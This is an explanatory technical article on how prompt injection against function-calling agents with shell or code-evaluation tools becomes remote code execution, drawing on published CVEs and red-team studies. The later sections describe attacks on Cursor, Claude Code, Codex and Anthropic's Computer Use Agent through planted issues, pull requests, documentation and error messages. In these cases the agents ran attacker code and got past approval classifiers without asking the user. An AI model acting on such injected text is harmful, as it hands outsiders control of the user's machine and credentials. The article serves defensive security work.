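# Function-calling agents that run shell commands: how control of the model becomes remote code execution

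## Function calling, shells and remote code execution

Function calling lets a large language model use ordinary software. The model outputs a short structured message that names a function and gives its arguments, and a separate program reads the message and runs the function. Developers use this technique to build AI agents, systems that work through a task with a series of function calls. Many agents include a function that runs shell commands, the typed commands programmers use to operate a computer. This is a large part of what makes agents good at software work, but anyone who can influence the model's output may also be able to choose what runs on the machine. An outsider's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine is called remote code execution (RCE).

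### The model writes a request and the harness runs it

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the model uses probabilities learned in training to predict which character, word or sequence of words might come next. The result can be a letter, a table or a working program, but it is still text, and predicting it does not open a file or start a process.

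Function calling lets a program act on some of that text. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer describes each function's name, purpose and arguments in a schema written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, builds a shopping assistant with three functions, which search for products, fetch the details of one product and ask the customer to clarify. When a customer types that they want a shirt, the model outputs the name of the search function and a keyword, and the surrounding program runs the search. Willison (2025), in *Large Language Models can run tools in your terminal with LLM 0.26*, calls the process a simple trick. The model outputs some agreed syntax and stops, the developer's code parses it and runs the function, and a new prompt returns the result to the model.

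A shell function works in the same way. In an example from Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the user wants a list of the Python files in the current directory, and the model's reply contains a tool call (another name for a function call) whose essential part is this:

```json
{"name": "bash", "input": {"command": "ls *.py"}}
```

The model's request to run `ls`, the standard command for listing files, has no effect on the machine until the developer's application extracts the command and runs it. The application then returns the file names to the model as more text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". With Anthropic's shell tool, the model chooses the command and the application handles everything else, including the shell process, the time limit and any safety checks.

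The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, parses its tool calls and carries them out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. This harness sends the model a prompt, executes any tool call that comes back, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Because each output is added to the prompt, a file the agent reads can influence the commands it requests next. The harness takes several steps between receiving a tool call and starting a process, and flaws can enter at each of them.

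Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, but shell commands from the bash tool run wherever the developer's application hosts its shell. That may be in a disposable container or on someone's laptop, which determines whose files a bad command can reach.

Agents can also get tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic proposed. Prakash points out that an agent can discover a server's tools by querying it at runtime, whereas the shopping assistant has a fixed set of three.

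### What a shell does with a line of text

A shell is the program that reads what a user types at a command prompt. In *What is a shell?*, GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, describes a shell as "both a command interpreter and a programming language". The second part of that description matters more for security, because a line of shell text is a small program.

In *Shell = Maybe*, Batchelder (2017) uses `grep`, a tool that searches files for a word, to explain how the shell interprets a command. Given the line `grep apple foo.txt`, the shell splits it at the spaces, takes the first word as the program to run, and passes that program the list of strings `grep`, `apple` and `foo.txt`. Quotation marks keep a phrase such as "red apple" as one item, and the shell strips them before `grep` starts. If the line ends in `*.txt`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all matching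 files, so `grep` never receives the asterisk. Other characters make the shell send a program's output to a file, feed it into another program, start a second command after the first, or insert one command's output into the text of another.

According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, Bash breaks its input into words and operators, parses these into commands, performs expansions and sets up any redirection of input and output before it starts the requested program. The command it runs can therefore look quite different from the line it received.

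A program can start another program by passing a shell string, which is one line of text for a shell to interpret, or by giving the operating system an argument list, which is a program name and separate arguments with no shell in between. The documentation for *subprocess*, Python's standard module for starting programs, generally recommends the list. The module uses a shell only if the programmer explicitly turns one on, so special characters otherwise reach the new program as ordinary characters. Batch files on Windows are an exception, because the operating system may start a shell for them anyway. If the argument list is `grep`, `apple` and `*.txt`, `grep` looks for a file literally named `*.txt` and probably doesn't find one.

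An argument list removes only the shell's interpretation. The program still interprets its own arguments, and some programs do surprising things when given certain arguments. The program may also be a shell. Anthropic's sample code starts Bash with an argument list and then writes each of the model's commands to Bash's input, so Bash interprets every character. Codex appears to mix the two forms. Bolin shows a tool definition in which the command is an array, then a sample call in which it is a single string.

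Whichever form the harness uses, the new process runs under a user account, and the operating system checks that account's permissions when the process opens a file or tries to change a setting. A process normally passes its account on to the processes it starts, and the operating system does not treat commands suggested by a model differently. If a programmer launches an agent from their own account, the agent's commands can usually read and delete whatever the programmer can. Python also gives a new process its parent's environment variables by default, and developers often keep passwords and access keys there. Docker's manual page *Shell Tool* describes one such function as executing arbitrary commands "in the user's environment".

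Developers give agents a shell mostly because the tools already exist. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, from Trail of Bits, a security company that audits agents, lists the advantages: standard search and version-control utilities run far faster than a reimplementation would, years of production use have exposed their edge cases, and a team that reuses them has less code to maintain and ships sooner. Docker counts the shell among an agent's most powerful tools because it covers building software, installing dependencies and querying online services, which would otherwise each need their own function. Anthropic also trains its models on thousands of successful runs with its own shell tool, and reports that they call it more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. A developer who removes the shell gives up most of these advantages.

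### Command injection, and the path from source to sink

Web applications were building shell commands from strangers' text long before language models could call functions. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the resulting flaw, known as command injection, in which a program builds an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising the characters that can change what the command does.

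One of MITRE's examples is a web page that looks up domain names. The program behind the page appends whatever a visitor types into a form to the name of a lookup tool, then passes the combined line to a shell. Entering `example.org` runs an ordinary lookup, but if the visitor adds a command separator and a second command, the shell runs both, because nothing in the line marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins. This gives the visitor remote code execution on the web server, with the web application's privileges. MITRE adds that the activity may appear to come from the application or its owner.

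Security reviewers trace such a flaw from source to sink. The source is where untrusted data enters the program, here the form field. The sink is where the data can do harm, here the call that passes the line to a shell. Between them the data crosses a trust boundary into a more trusted part of the system, and the program must check it there. The lookup page could have rejected any input that was not formatted as a domain name. It could also have used an argument list at the sink, so that no shell would interpret the input.

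The programmer of the lookup page chose which program would run and meant visitors to supply only an argument. MITRE distinguishes this from a mistake in which a program accepts an entire command as input and passes it to the operating system. In that second case, the programmer never intended untrusted people to reach the input but probably overlooked a way they could. An agent with a general shell tool looks much more like the second case. Its harness is designed to accept complete commands, so escaping the special characters inside them achieves little, because someone who controls the request can name the program they want.

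An agent can be made to run code even without a shell tool. Prakash warns against invoking functions through Python's `eval`, which runs whatever expression it receives, because a manipulated model could then cause unauthorised code to run. The first version of the shopping assistant in the same article nevertheless uses `eval` to unpack the model's arguments, and a later version replaces it with a library that parses them as data. The assistant has no shell tool, but in the first version a harmless-looking product search could have carried code into the process because the harness treated the model's output as trustworthy.

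### Prompt injection

An outsider can exploit any of this only if their words influence what the model writes. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the model reads it in a file, a web page or the result of a tool call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, illustrates the indirect kind with a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model acts on it as though the recruiter had written it. The candidate's only access to the system is submitting a CV. Agents that read code repositories and web pages have many more such openings, and researchers have demonstrated attacks through many of them.

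### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models and is known in operating-system security as the confused deputy. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates it with a story he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

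Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff might add more. The code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became dangerous only when the compiler gained a new permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy concludes that the compiler acted on authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority for them.

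His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

An agent closely fits the description of a confused deputy. The harness runs with the user's privileges, but the text that leads to a tool call may come from the user, the developer, or a stranger's web page. A tool call like the one above names a command but doesn't record whose instructions led to it. As at Tymshare, the operating system lets the process proceed because its permissions are valid.

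The comparison is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem. In Hardy's compiler, the name of the debugging file arrived through one identifiable parameter, so a designer could attach the user's authority to it. A model produces its request from everything in its prompt, so there is no comparable parameter to attach authority to. David C also says that designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he regards language models as "inherently confusable" and argues for limiting the damage instead. He equates the potential damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If one of the tools is an unrestricted shell, that worst case is RCE by proxy, in which the attacker steers the model and the harness runs what the model requests. The attacker doesn't need an account on the machine or a connection to it.

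## How a tool call becomes a running process

A tool call passes through several pieces of ordinary software before anything runs. The harness sends descriptions of the available tools to the model, which writes a call. A parser extracts the call from the model's output, and a dispatcher picks a function, called the handler, to process it. The handler builds a command or a piece of code, an interpreter runs it, and the harness returns the result to the model. Each stage checks some properties of the call and relies on others without checking them. RCE by proxy becomes possible when no stage checks what a value will do once an interpreter reads it.

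In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, traces a call through these stages in LoLLMs, an open-source program that gives users one interface to many models. His example starts with a user's request for a calculation and ends with the code that works out the answer. A made-up tool that counts lines in a log file is an even simpler example, and a few lines of code can show where the danger arises.

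### From tool description to tool call

In the format that OpenAI uses, the harness would describe the log counter to the model like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "count_lines",
  "description": "Count the lines in app.log that contain a phrase.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"phrase": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["phrase"],
    "additionalProperties": false
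  },
  "strict": true
}
```

OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions, using a syntax the model learned in training. LoLLMs similarly lists each function in its own system prompt, with a description and parameters, and has the model request one by writing a JSON block with the function's name and parameter values. In both systems the description is only text for the model to read. Neither checks that a description such as "count the lines" matches the code that will run.

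The harness controls which functions it advertises, and a mistake there can be serious. Microsoft (2026) reports one, CVE-2026-25592, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. A label in the code had accidentally turned a function that copied files from a sandbox to the host machine into a tool, so the model could choose where on the host the files went. An attacker who could inject a prompt could therefore place a program where the host would later run it. Microsoft removed the label so that the model could no longer call the function, and added a check on the destination for developers who call it from their own code.

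Given the description above and a question about errors, the model writes a call whose essential content is this:

```json
{"name": "count_lines", "arguments": {"phrase": "ERROR"}}
```

OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments in the model's calls reliably match the schema. Without it, adherence is best effort. By default, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert a schema to strict form and falls back to best effort if it can't, while the older Chat Completions API is not strict unless the developer asks. A harness that depends on the types being right should check them itself.

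For the log counter, even a perfectly enforced schema ensures only that the call has one field named `phrase` and that the field contains a string. That string could be `ERROR`, a sentence in French or a complete shell command. Its effect depends on the rules of the shell or Python interpreter that reads it, and the schema doesn't describe those rules.

Developers can narrow a schema with an enum, which is a fixed list of permitted values. A tool that needs only a log level, for example, could accept only `ERROR`, `WARNING` and `INFO`. OpenAI also lets developers attach a grammar to a tool that takes free text, and one of its examples restricts the model to timestamps in a single format. These restrictions work well when the legitimate values form a small or regular set, but a log search phrase could be almost anything the application prints, including punctuation that a shell treats as special.

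### Parsing and dispatch

Hosted services usually separate tool calls from the rest of the model's output. OpenAI's Responses API, for example, returns each call as its own item, with a name and JSON-encoded arguments, and one response may contain several calls. LoLLMs has to find the calls itself, so its parser looks for code blocks in the generated text, tries to read each one as JSON, and skips those that fail. LoLLMs then treats correct formatting as sufficient grounds for carrying out a call.

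A standard JSON parser turns text into values such as strings, numbers and lists without running any of it, so parsing a tool call is normally safe unless a programmer uses a code evaluator instead.

The dispatcher then looks up the function's name. LoLLMs searches its table of function definitions and, if it finds the name, calls the matching function with the model's parameters. OpenAI's sample dispatcher compares the name with those it knows and raises an error for any other. The model therefore can't call a function that the developer never registered, even if an attacker steers it. However, both dispatchers restrict only the name and pass the parameter values straight through to the function. The LoLLMs code includes a comment that the parameters are assumed to map directly onto the function's arguments.

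In the log counter, an outsider can use the dispatcher to reach a file-deletion function only if the application has one. Even without one, the outsider may be able to delete files through `count_lines`, depending on the handler.

### The handler, written with and without a shell

One way to write the handler in Python is to build a shell string:

```python
def count_lines(phrase):
    command = "grep -c " + phrase + " app.log"
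    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The `-c` option makes `grep` print the number of matching lines. When the phrase is `ERROR`, the handler builds `grep -c ERROR app.log`, and the shell runs it correctly. A developer who tests the tool with single words will see nothing wrong.

Now suppose a user asks how often the log contains the words "disk full". The model puts the phrase in the call, as it should, and the schema accepts it. The handler builds this line:

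```
grep -c disk full app.log
```

The shell splits the line at the spaces, so `grep` looks for `disk` in the files `full` and `app.log`. The user gets a confusing answer even though nobody has attacked anything. The model wrote the space as part of the data, but the shell treated it as syntax. If the phrase contained a command separator, the shell would also run whatever followed it, as with the domain-lookup page.

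Adding quotation marks around the phrase would fix the search for "disk full", but the phrase may contain a quotation mark too. A programmer can escape every special character, and must then do so correctly for the shell in use, each time a value enters a command. With an argument list, the problem doesn't come up:

```python
def count_lines(phrase):
    args = ["grep", "-c", phrase, "app.log"]
    result = subprocess.run(args, capture_output=True, text=True)
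    return result.stdout
```

Now `disk full` reaches `grep` as a single argument, and `grep` treats a semicolon in the phrase as ordinary text to search for. The tool description, the schema and the model's call are identical in both versions, so a reviewer who saw only those could not tell the safe tool from the unsafe one.

The argument-list version also follows OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. The program, the option and the file name are in the code, and only the phrase comes from the model. `grep` still treats that phrase as a pattern in which a full stop matches any character, so a search for `10.5` also counts lines that contain `1005`. It may also read a phrase that starts with a hyphen as an option, which allows argument injection.

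LoLLMs uses a Python interpreter at this step instead of a shell. Its `calculate` function takes a mathematical expression from the model and passes it to Python's `eval`, with the built-in functions removed and only names from the standard mathematics module available. The function relies on the expression being arithmetic, but Python expressions can do much more, and LoLLMs later had to fix a vulnerability in this function, CVE-2024-6982.

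### The result goes back to the model

In LoLLMs, the calculated value returns to the model, which uses it to write the user's answer. Under OpenAI's guide, the developer chooses the format of a result, which is typically a string that the model interprets as needed. The result doesn't have to reflect everything the process did. A command that changed a file and then printed a number would give the model the same text as one that only printed the number.

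The result also goes into the model's next prompt, but the log counter returns only a number, so an outsider can influence very little through it. Users would probably find the tool more helpful if the developer removed `-c` so that it returned the matching lines. But if `app.log` records requests to a website, some of its text comes from strangers, and the tool would then copy that text into the prompt. The argument list would still protect the `grep` command, but the strangers' text may influence the next tool call, which could go to a different, less secure handler.

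### When this amounts to remote code execution

A handler with a flaw in it is not necessarily a route to RCE by proxy. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. An outsider can influence the model's input.
2. A value that the model writes reaches an interpreter.
3. The resulting process has authority worth having.

If a programmer runs the shell-string log counter on their own laptop, types every question themselves and gets back only numbers, the handler has a bug but no outsider is involved. The programmer could have typed the same commands into a terminal. If a company puts the same handler behind a public support page, any visitor could cause commands to run on the company's server.

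The argument-list version does not meet the second condition, at least for the shell. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from JFrog, a software company that also does security research, makes a related distinction between "isolated" and "integrated" prompt injections. An injection is isolated when the model has no link to anything that can act, so the damage stays in the generated text. It is integrated when the model's output feeds into command execution or decision-making.

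Authority is the condition that needs the most judgement. Code that runs in an empty container with no network access and no credentials can waste computing time and falsify its own output, but little else. The same code in a process that holds a company's database password is a serious breach. Many containers that developers consider isolated fall between these cases because they hold an access key or a copy of the source code.

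*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) gives a formal definition that covers the middle condition and part of the first. It also introduces LLMSmith, a system that finds remote code execution flaws in the frameworks developers use to build applications on language models. LLMSmith searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that begin at an API (a function the framework offers to application developers) and end at a function that can execute code.

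An API is vulnerable, by their definition, if it receives user input as a parameter, involves a language model, and eventually executes code that comes either from the model's response or from the user's input. In symbols:

```
∀A_v [ A_v(I_user) → ∃E [ E(C) ∧ (C ∈ M(I_user) ∨ I_user) ] ]
```

A_v is a vulnerable API, I_user is the user's input, and M(I_user) is the response of the model M to that input. E is an API that can execute code, and C is the code. The formula means that calling any vulnerable API with the user's input leads to some executor E running code C, where C comes from the model's response or from the input itself. The notation is a little loose at the end, since I_user alone is not a statement that can be true or false. The last part presumably means that C comes from I_user.

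One example is a function in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, that creates an agent to answer questions about a table of data. The function gives the agent a tool for running Python. A user's question goes into a prompt template, the model replies with code, and the tool passes that code to `exec`, Python's function for running program text.

The definition fits this example well because the model writes the whole program. It fits the shell-string log counter less well because the handler assembles the command line C from its own text and a phrase from the model, and that phrase may not be runnable alone. The definition covers both examples if "comes from" includes cases where the model supplies only a fragment of C, and any practical search for these flaws has to include such cases.

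The definition also doesn't account for what the process is allowed to do or for checks along the way. An API that runs code in a sealed container meets it as well as one that runs code on a production server. I_user also does not obviously include a web page or file that the model reads for the user. A match therefore identifies a path worth testing, and Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could exploit the paths that LLMSmith found.

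### Three designs for a tool

What an outsider gains by steering the model depends largely on how much of the final command the model writes.

With a general shell tool, the model writes the whole command. OpenAI's *Shell* describes the company's current version, which is designed to run the model's commands either in a container that OpenAI hosts or on a machine that the developer provides. OpenAI warns that running arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and tells developers always to sandbox them. The two options give the process different authority. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound network access by default and don't run commands with administrator rights, whereas on the developer's machine such limits exist only if the developer sets them up.

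An argument list does not make a general shell tool safer. The sample harness in OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide that the company marks as outdated, runs the model's command as an argument list without a shell in between. A comment beside that step reads "here we just trust the command!", and OpenAI notes in the guide that it left out security checks for brevity. The argument list protected the log counter because the developer had fixed its first item, `grep`. In OpenAI's sample, the model also supplies the first item, which can be any program on the machine, including a shell. The sample takes the working directory and additional environment variables from the model's call as well.

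A narrow tool whose handler evaluates text can be almost as powerful, and is much harder to recognise. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this with a hotel finder built on Semantic Kernel. The tool took one string, the name of a city. If a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model supplied `Paris`. Semantic Kernel's default filter put the name between quotation marks in a line of Python that compared it with each hotel's city, then ran the line with `eval`. A value containing a quotation mark could end the string early, and Python would treat the rest as code. With a single prompt, the researchers made the agent's host machine open its calculator, a conventional and harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started a different program.

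Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger, so before running a filter, their code checked that it was a single expression of the expected kind, searched it for names on a denylist, and removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers got around these defenses, partly because the denylist was incomplete. The fix for the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, came in version 1.39.4 of the Python package and relies mostly on allowlists. A filter may now contain comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. It may call only approved functions, and the only bare name it may use is the one for the record being examined. Microsoft generally advises developers to treat every tool parameter that the model can influence as though an attacker controlled it.

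When a tool wraps a command-line program, as the log counter does, what an outsider can do depends on how the handler runs that program. If the handler uses a shell string, anyone who can get a command separator into the phrase has a general shell tool. If it uses an argument list, the outsider controls only one argument to one known program. An outsider can't do much with an argument to `grep`, but other programs can do considerably more with theirs.

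The log counter, the hotel search and the LoLLMs calculator have nearly the same interface for the model, since each is a named function with one string parameter. An attacker who controlled that string could run code through the hotel search or the shell-string log counter, but not by adding shell syntax to the argument-list version. To assess a tool, a reviewer has to read its handler and any libraries it calls.

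### Published flaws, by sink and fix

The libraries matter because a sink can be several layers below the tool, as in LangChain's mathematics chain, an early case from 2023. A chain in LangChain is a component that puts the user's input into a prompt template, sends it to a model, and uses the reply to trigger a further step. The mathematics chain was for questions such as the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The model translated the question into Python, and the chain ran the code. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) identifies the sink as Python's `exec` and lists LangChain versions through 0.0.131 as affected.

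*Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* comes from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It traces the flaw to the naive assumption that a prompt template about mathematics would lead the model to produce only mathematical code. Anyone who can put text into the prompt may control the model's output, so the trust boundary lay between that output and the Python interpreter, where the chain checked nothing. Several people found the problem independently. A third party reported it publicly on 30 January 2023, two more reports followed in February, and NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not dealt with it. LangChain version 0.0.141 blocked the attack that NVIDIA had found.

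LangChain's replacement for `exec` was also vulnerable. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, a machine-written summary from a cloud security company, one early proposal was to replace `exec` with `eval`. That would have helped little, because a single Python expression can do great harm. LangChain instead adopted `numexpr`, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. Within months, CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023), an advisory republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, recorded that an attacker could run code through the library's `evaluate` function. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, also a machine-written summary, explains that `numexpr` passed the expression to `eval` without properly sanitising it. LangChain's developers had unknowingly replaced their own code evaluator with one inside a dependency. The fixes came in `numexpr` 2.8.5 and LangChain 0.0.308.

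The 2024 flaw in Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries, also came from passing model output to `exec`. JFrog's researchers found a more serious problem in the library's charts than in its queries, where they had expected the weakness to be. After running a query, the library would by default ask the model to write Python code for a chart of the results, then execute the reply. The chart prompt contained the user's question and the database query the model had just written from it, so an outsider's words could reach the chart code through either one. The prompt told the model to respond with only Python code, but this did not rule out malicious code.

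JFrog reported the flaw, CVE-2024-5565, and the maintainer published a hardening guide for users in response. A mathematics tool can use a calculator instead of a general interpreter because arithmetic is a small language, but chart code is harder to replace. A developer could have the model choose from a fixed set of chart types, which would remove the step that executes model-written code but limit users to those types.

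Developers have continued to build tools on evaluators. Langroid, a Python framework for language model applications, includes LanceDocChatAgent, an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. Its query plan has a field for a calculation on a dataframe, which is a table of data in the Python library pandas. The agent ran this calculation with pandas' `eval` function. According to *CVE-2025-46725* in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker might use the field to make the agent run malicious commands and compromise the host. The May 2025 fix, version 0.53.15, sanitises the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", and its documentation includes a warning about the remaining risk.

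That cautious wording turned out to be justified. The same release had added a filter to TableChatAgent, another Langroid agent that used pandas' `eval`. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes the original flaw in *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-25481* reported that attackers could bypass the filter, partly because one of its checks returned a negative answer for invalid input instead of stopping the evaluation with an error. Langroid patched this in version 0.59.32. In both Langroid and Semantic Kernel, the developers knew that model-written text reached an evaluator and put a filter in front of it, but both filters had gaps.

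NVIDIA's red team, which has assessed dozens of AI applications, lists running `exec` or `eval` on model output with too little isolation among the most serious problems it keeps finding. It recommends removing `exec` and `eval` where possible. The application would instead parse the model's response to identify the requested action, then map that action to a predefined set of permitted functions. A hotel search written this way would compare two strings in ordinary code, so a quotation mark in a city's name would have no special meaning. For applications that need to run generated code, NVIDIA recommends an isolated sandbox.

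Mapping calls to safe functions would not have prevented the last of these flaws, CVE-2025-9141, because the sink was in the parser. Organisations use vLLM to run language models on their own servers. Different models write tool calls in different formats, so vLLM has several parsers. The one for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, converted each parameter from text into a value of the right type. When it didn't know the type, it used Python's `eval`. Prakash took essentially the same shortcut in the first version of the shopping assistant, but many applications might share vLLM's parser.

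According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, the vulnerable code could be reached only if the operator had turned on tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the parameter's type was missing or unrecognised. The flaw appeared in version 0.10.0 and was fixed in 0.10.1.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10 and says that any authenticated user could run code on the server by getting the model to include that code in a tool call's argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact as important rather than critical because the attacker would need a valid login. That reasoning is sound for a server that only trusted staff can use, but weaker if the logged-in user is an application that passes along text from the public.

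In every other case above, the code ran in a handler or a library it used, after the application had received the call. In vLLM, the code ran on the model server while the parser was still preparing the call, before any application could check the arguments or reject the call. An application could have met the parser's conditions for calling `eval` even if its only tool was the argument-list version of the log counter, provided the tool's schema omitted the type of `phrase`.

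## How an outsider's text reaches the model

An agent's prompt usually includes text from several people, some of whom may be strangers. Who they are depends mostly on the agent's job. A support agent has to read customers' messages and a coding agent has to read other people's code, so a developer can't simply keep outsiders' text out.

### Users of a hosted service

Customers of a hosted agent are outsiders whose requests can lead the agent to run commands on the operator's computers. The operator has to pass their text to the model because the service exists to act on it. Such outsiders could exploit Vanna.AI's chart flaw whenever a developer put the library behind a public question box.

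Praetorian's *Which Came First System Prompt or RCE* describes the security company's test of an AI application whose agent could run code in a sandbox. The testers asked the agent to run a program. The model checked the files, classified the program as harmless and ran it, which gave the testers a shell in the sandbox. They had only an ordinary user's permissions there, but the operator had put most of the application inside the sandbox, where the sandbox could not protect it. The testers found the application's system prompts, its MCP tool definitions and the server code that ran its integrations.

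### Files, issues and pull requests in a repository

Coding agents read repositories, and on a public project much of the text comes from people the maintainers have never met. Anyone can usually open an issue, which reports a bug or asks for a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. An agent has to read the report to fix a bug, and to review a change properly it has to read the change and often run it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* reproduces part of the system prompt of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The prompt describes issues and pull requests as useful sources and tells the model to look up their full details when they seem relevant.

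NVIDIA researchers presented tests of this channel at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They created a repository for a fake Python data-analysis library and tried to run code on its maintainers' computers. Their first target was the demonstration release of Anthropic's Computer Use Agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots. When the user asked for help with the repository's open issues, the agent opened one that the researchers had planted and ran a command from it, which gave the researchers a shell on the user's machine. Anthropic had released the agent with a warning that prompt injection was possible and that people should run it only in an isolated environment.

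When Cursor's agent was given the same issue, it recognised an attempt to download and run remote code, warned the user and refused to continue. The researchers then switched to a pull request that added a package to the project's dependencies, the outside software that the project needs. The user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests. To test the proposed changes, the agent fetched them and installed the dependencies, and the installation ran the researchers' code on the user's computer.

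The text of the issue contained the dangerous command. The pull request looked like a routine change, and the model responded with a routine step that many human reviewers would also have taken. A check for suspicious instructions is therefore likely to catch the attack in the issue more often than the one in the pull request.

NVIDIA assumed that the user had turned on Cursor's auto-run feature, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. The researchers don't name the model Cursor used or give success rates, so the tests show that both attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. They also report no specific fix from either vendor. Cursor offers companies settings that turn off auto-run or restrict it to an allowlist, and it can run background agents in containers on its own cloud.

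In a 2026 study known as Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, used documentation to reach the model. The user asked the agents to test the security of an open-source library, a job that AI companies advertise their agents for. The researchers added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic coordinates, along with documentation that led the agents to the program. None of geopy's own code used it.

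The researchers tested two command-line coding agents:

| Agent | Versions | Models | Approval setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto-mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

Both settings use an AI classifier to decide which actions can run without a person's approval. The vendors present these settings as safer than letting the agent run everything. In the study, both agents examined the added program, judged it safe and useful for the review, and ran it without asking the user. That gave the researchers code execution on the machine or container that hosted the agent. They stopped there and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

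The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in them, but both models still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

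The AI Now Institute says that the attack succeeded many times but gives no success rate. Its researchers also warn that results may vary between runs and as the vendors change their systems. They use the findings to argue against rapidly deploying AI agents for cyber defence, especially in critical infrastructure. The study supports concern about agents that can run code while inspecting untrusted software, but it didn't measure how many real vulnerabilities such agents find, so it doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

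A vendor would have trouble closing this channel because an agent reviewing a library has good reason to read the library's documentation. Previous attacks on Claude Code used configuration files, and Claude Code can ask for approval before it applies one. The researchers count three Anthropic patches for that route in the six months before the study. The disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover the documentation attack. The researchers informed both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but report no fix.

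An outsider who doesn't own a popular library can still use this channel by compromising a maintainer's account and adding files to a legitimate project. Automated updates may then distribute those files. The AI Now Institute points out that some development teams might use an agent to check each update for such tampering. That check would give the attacker's text to an agent that can run code.

### Error messages and tool results

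When a program fails, an agent often reads the error message, changes something and tries again. If the harness withheld error messages, the agent could rarely get past its first mistake. But those messages come from whoever wrote the program, who may be an outsider, and outsiders also write much of the text that other tools return.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated the problem with Claude Code for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. A developer asked the agent to get a newly downloaded project running. The project failed with an ordinary-looking error, and Claude Code ran the setup command that the message recommended. The setup process fetched another command from outside the repository and ran it, while the developer saw only normal setup messages. An attacker could then type commands on the machine under the developer's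 account and read any passwords and access keys in the environment.

Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code, since the harmful command arrived only when the setup process ran. This is true of the final command, but it perhaps slightly understates the risk in the repository itself. One of its scripts would run whatever text an outside server returned, and a careful reviewer might have objected to that without seeing the text. A scanner that looks for known malicious code would probably miss the script, though, and an attacker could change the command later without touching the repository.

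The demonstration is also a borderline case of prompt injection, because the error message contained a fix for the user's problem and no instruction for Claude Code to disregard its user. A person following the project's instructions by hand would have run the same command. The main difference is that a person might have looked at the script first, whereas the developer had left the whole job to the agent.

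Hall and Engelbrecht don't name the underlying model or give a success rate, and they mention no fix from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. An agent can't always determine the fetched content in advance, because the server may return something different when the script runs.

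### Systems the agent inspects

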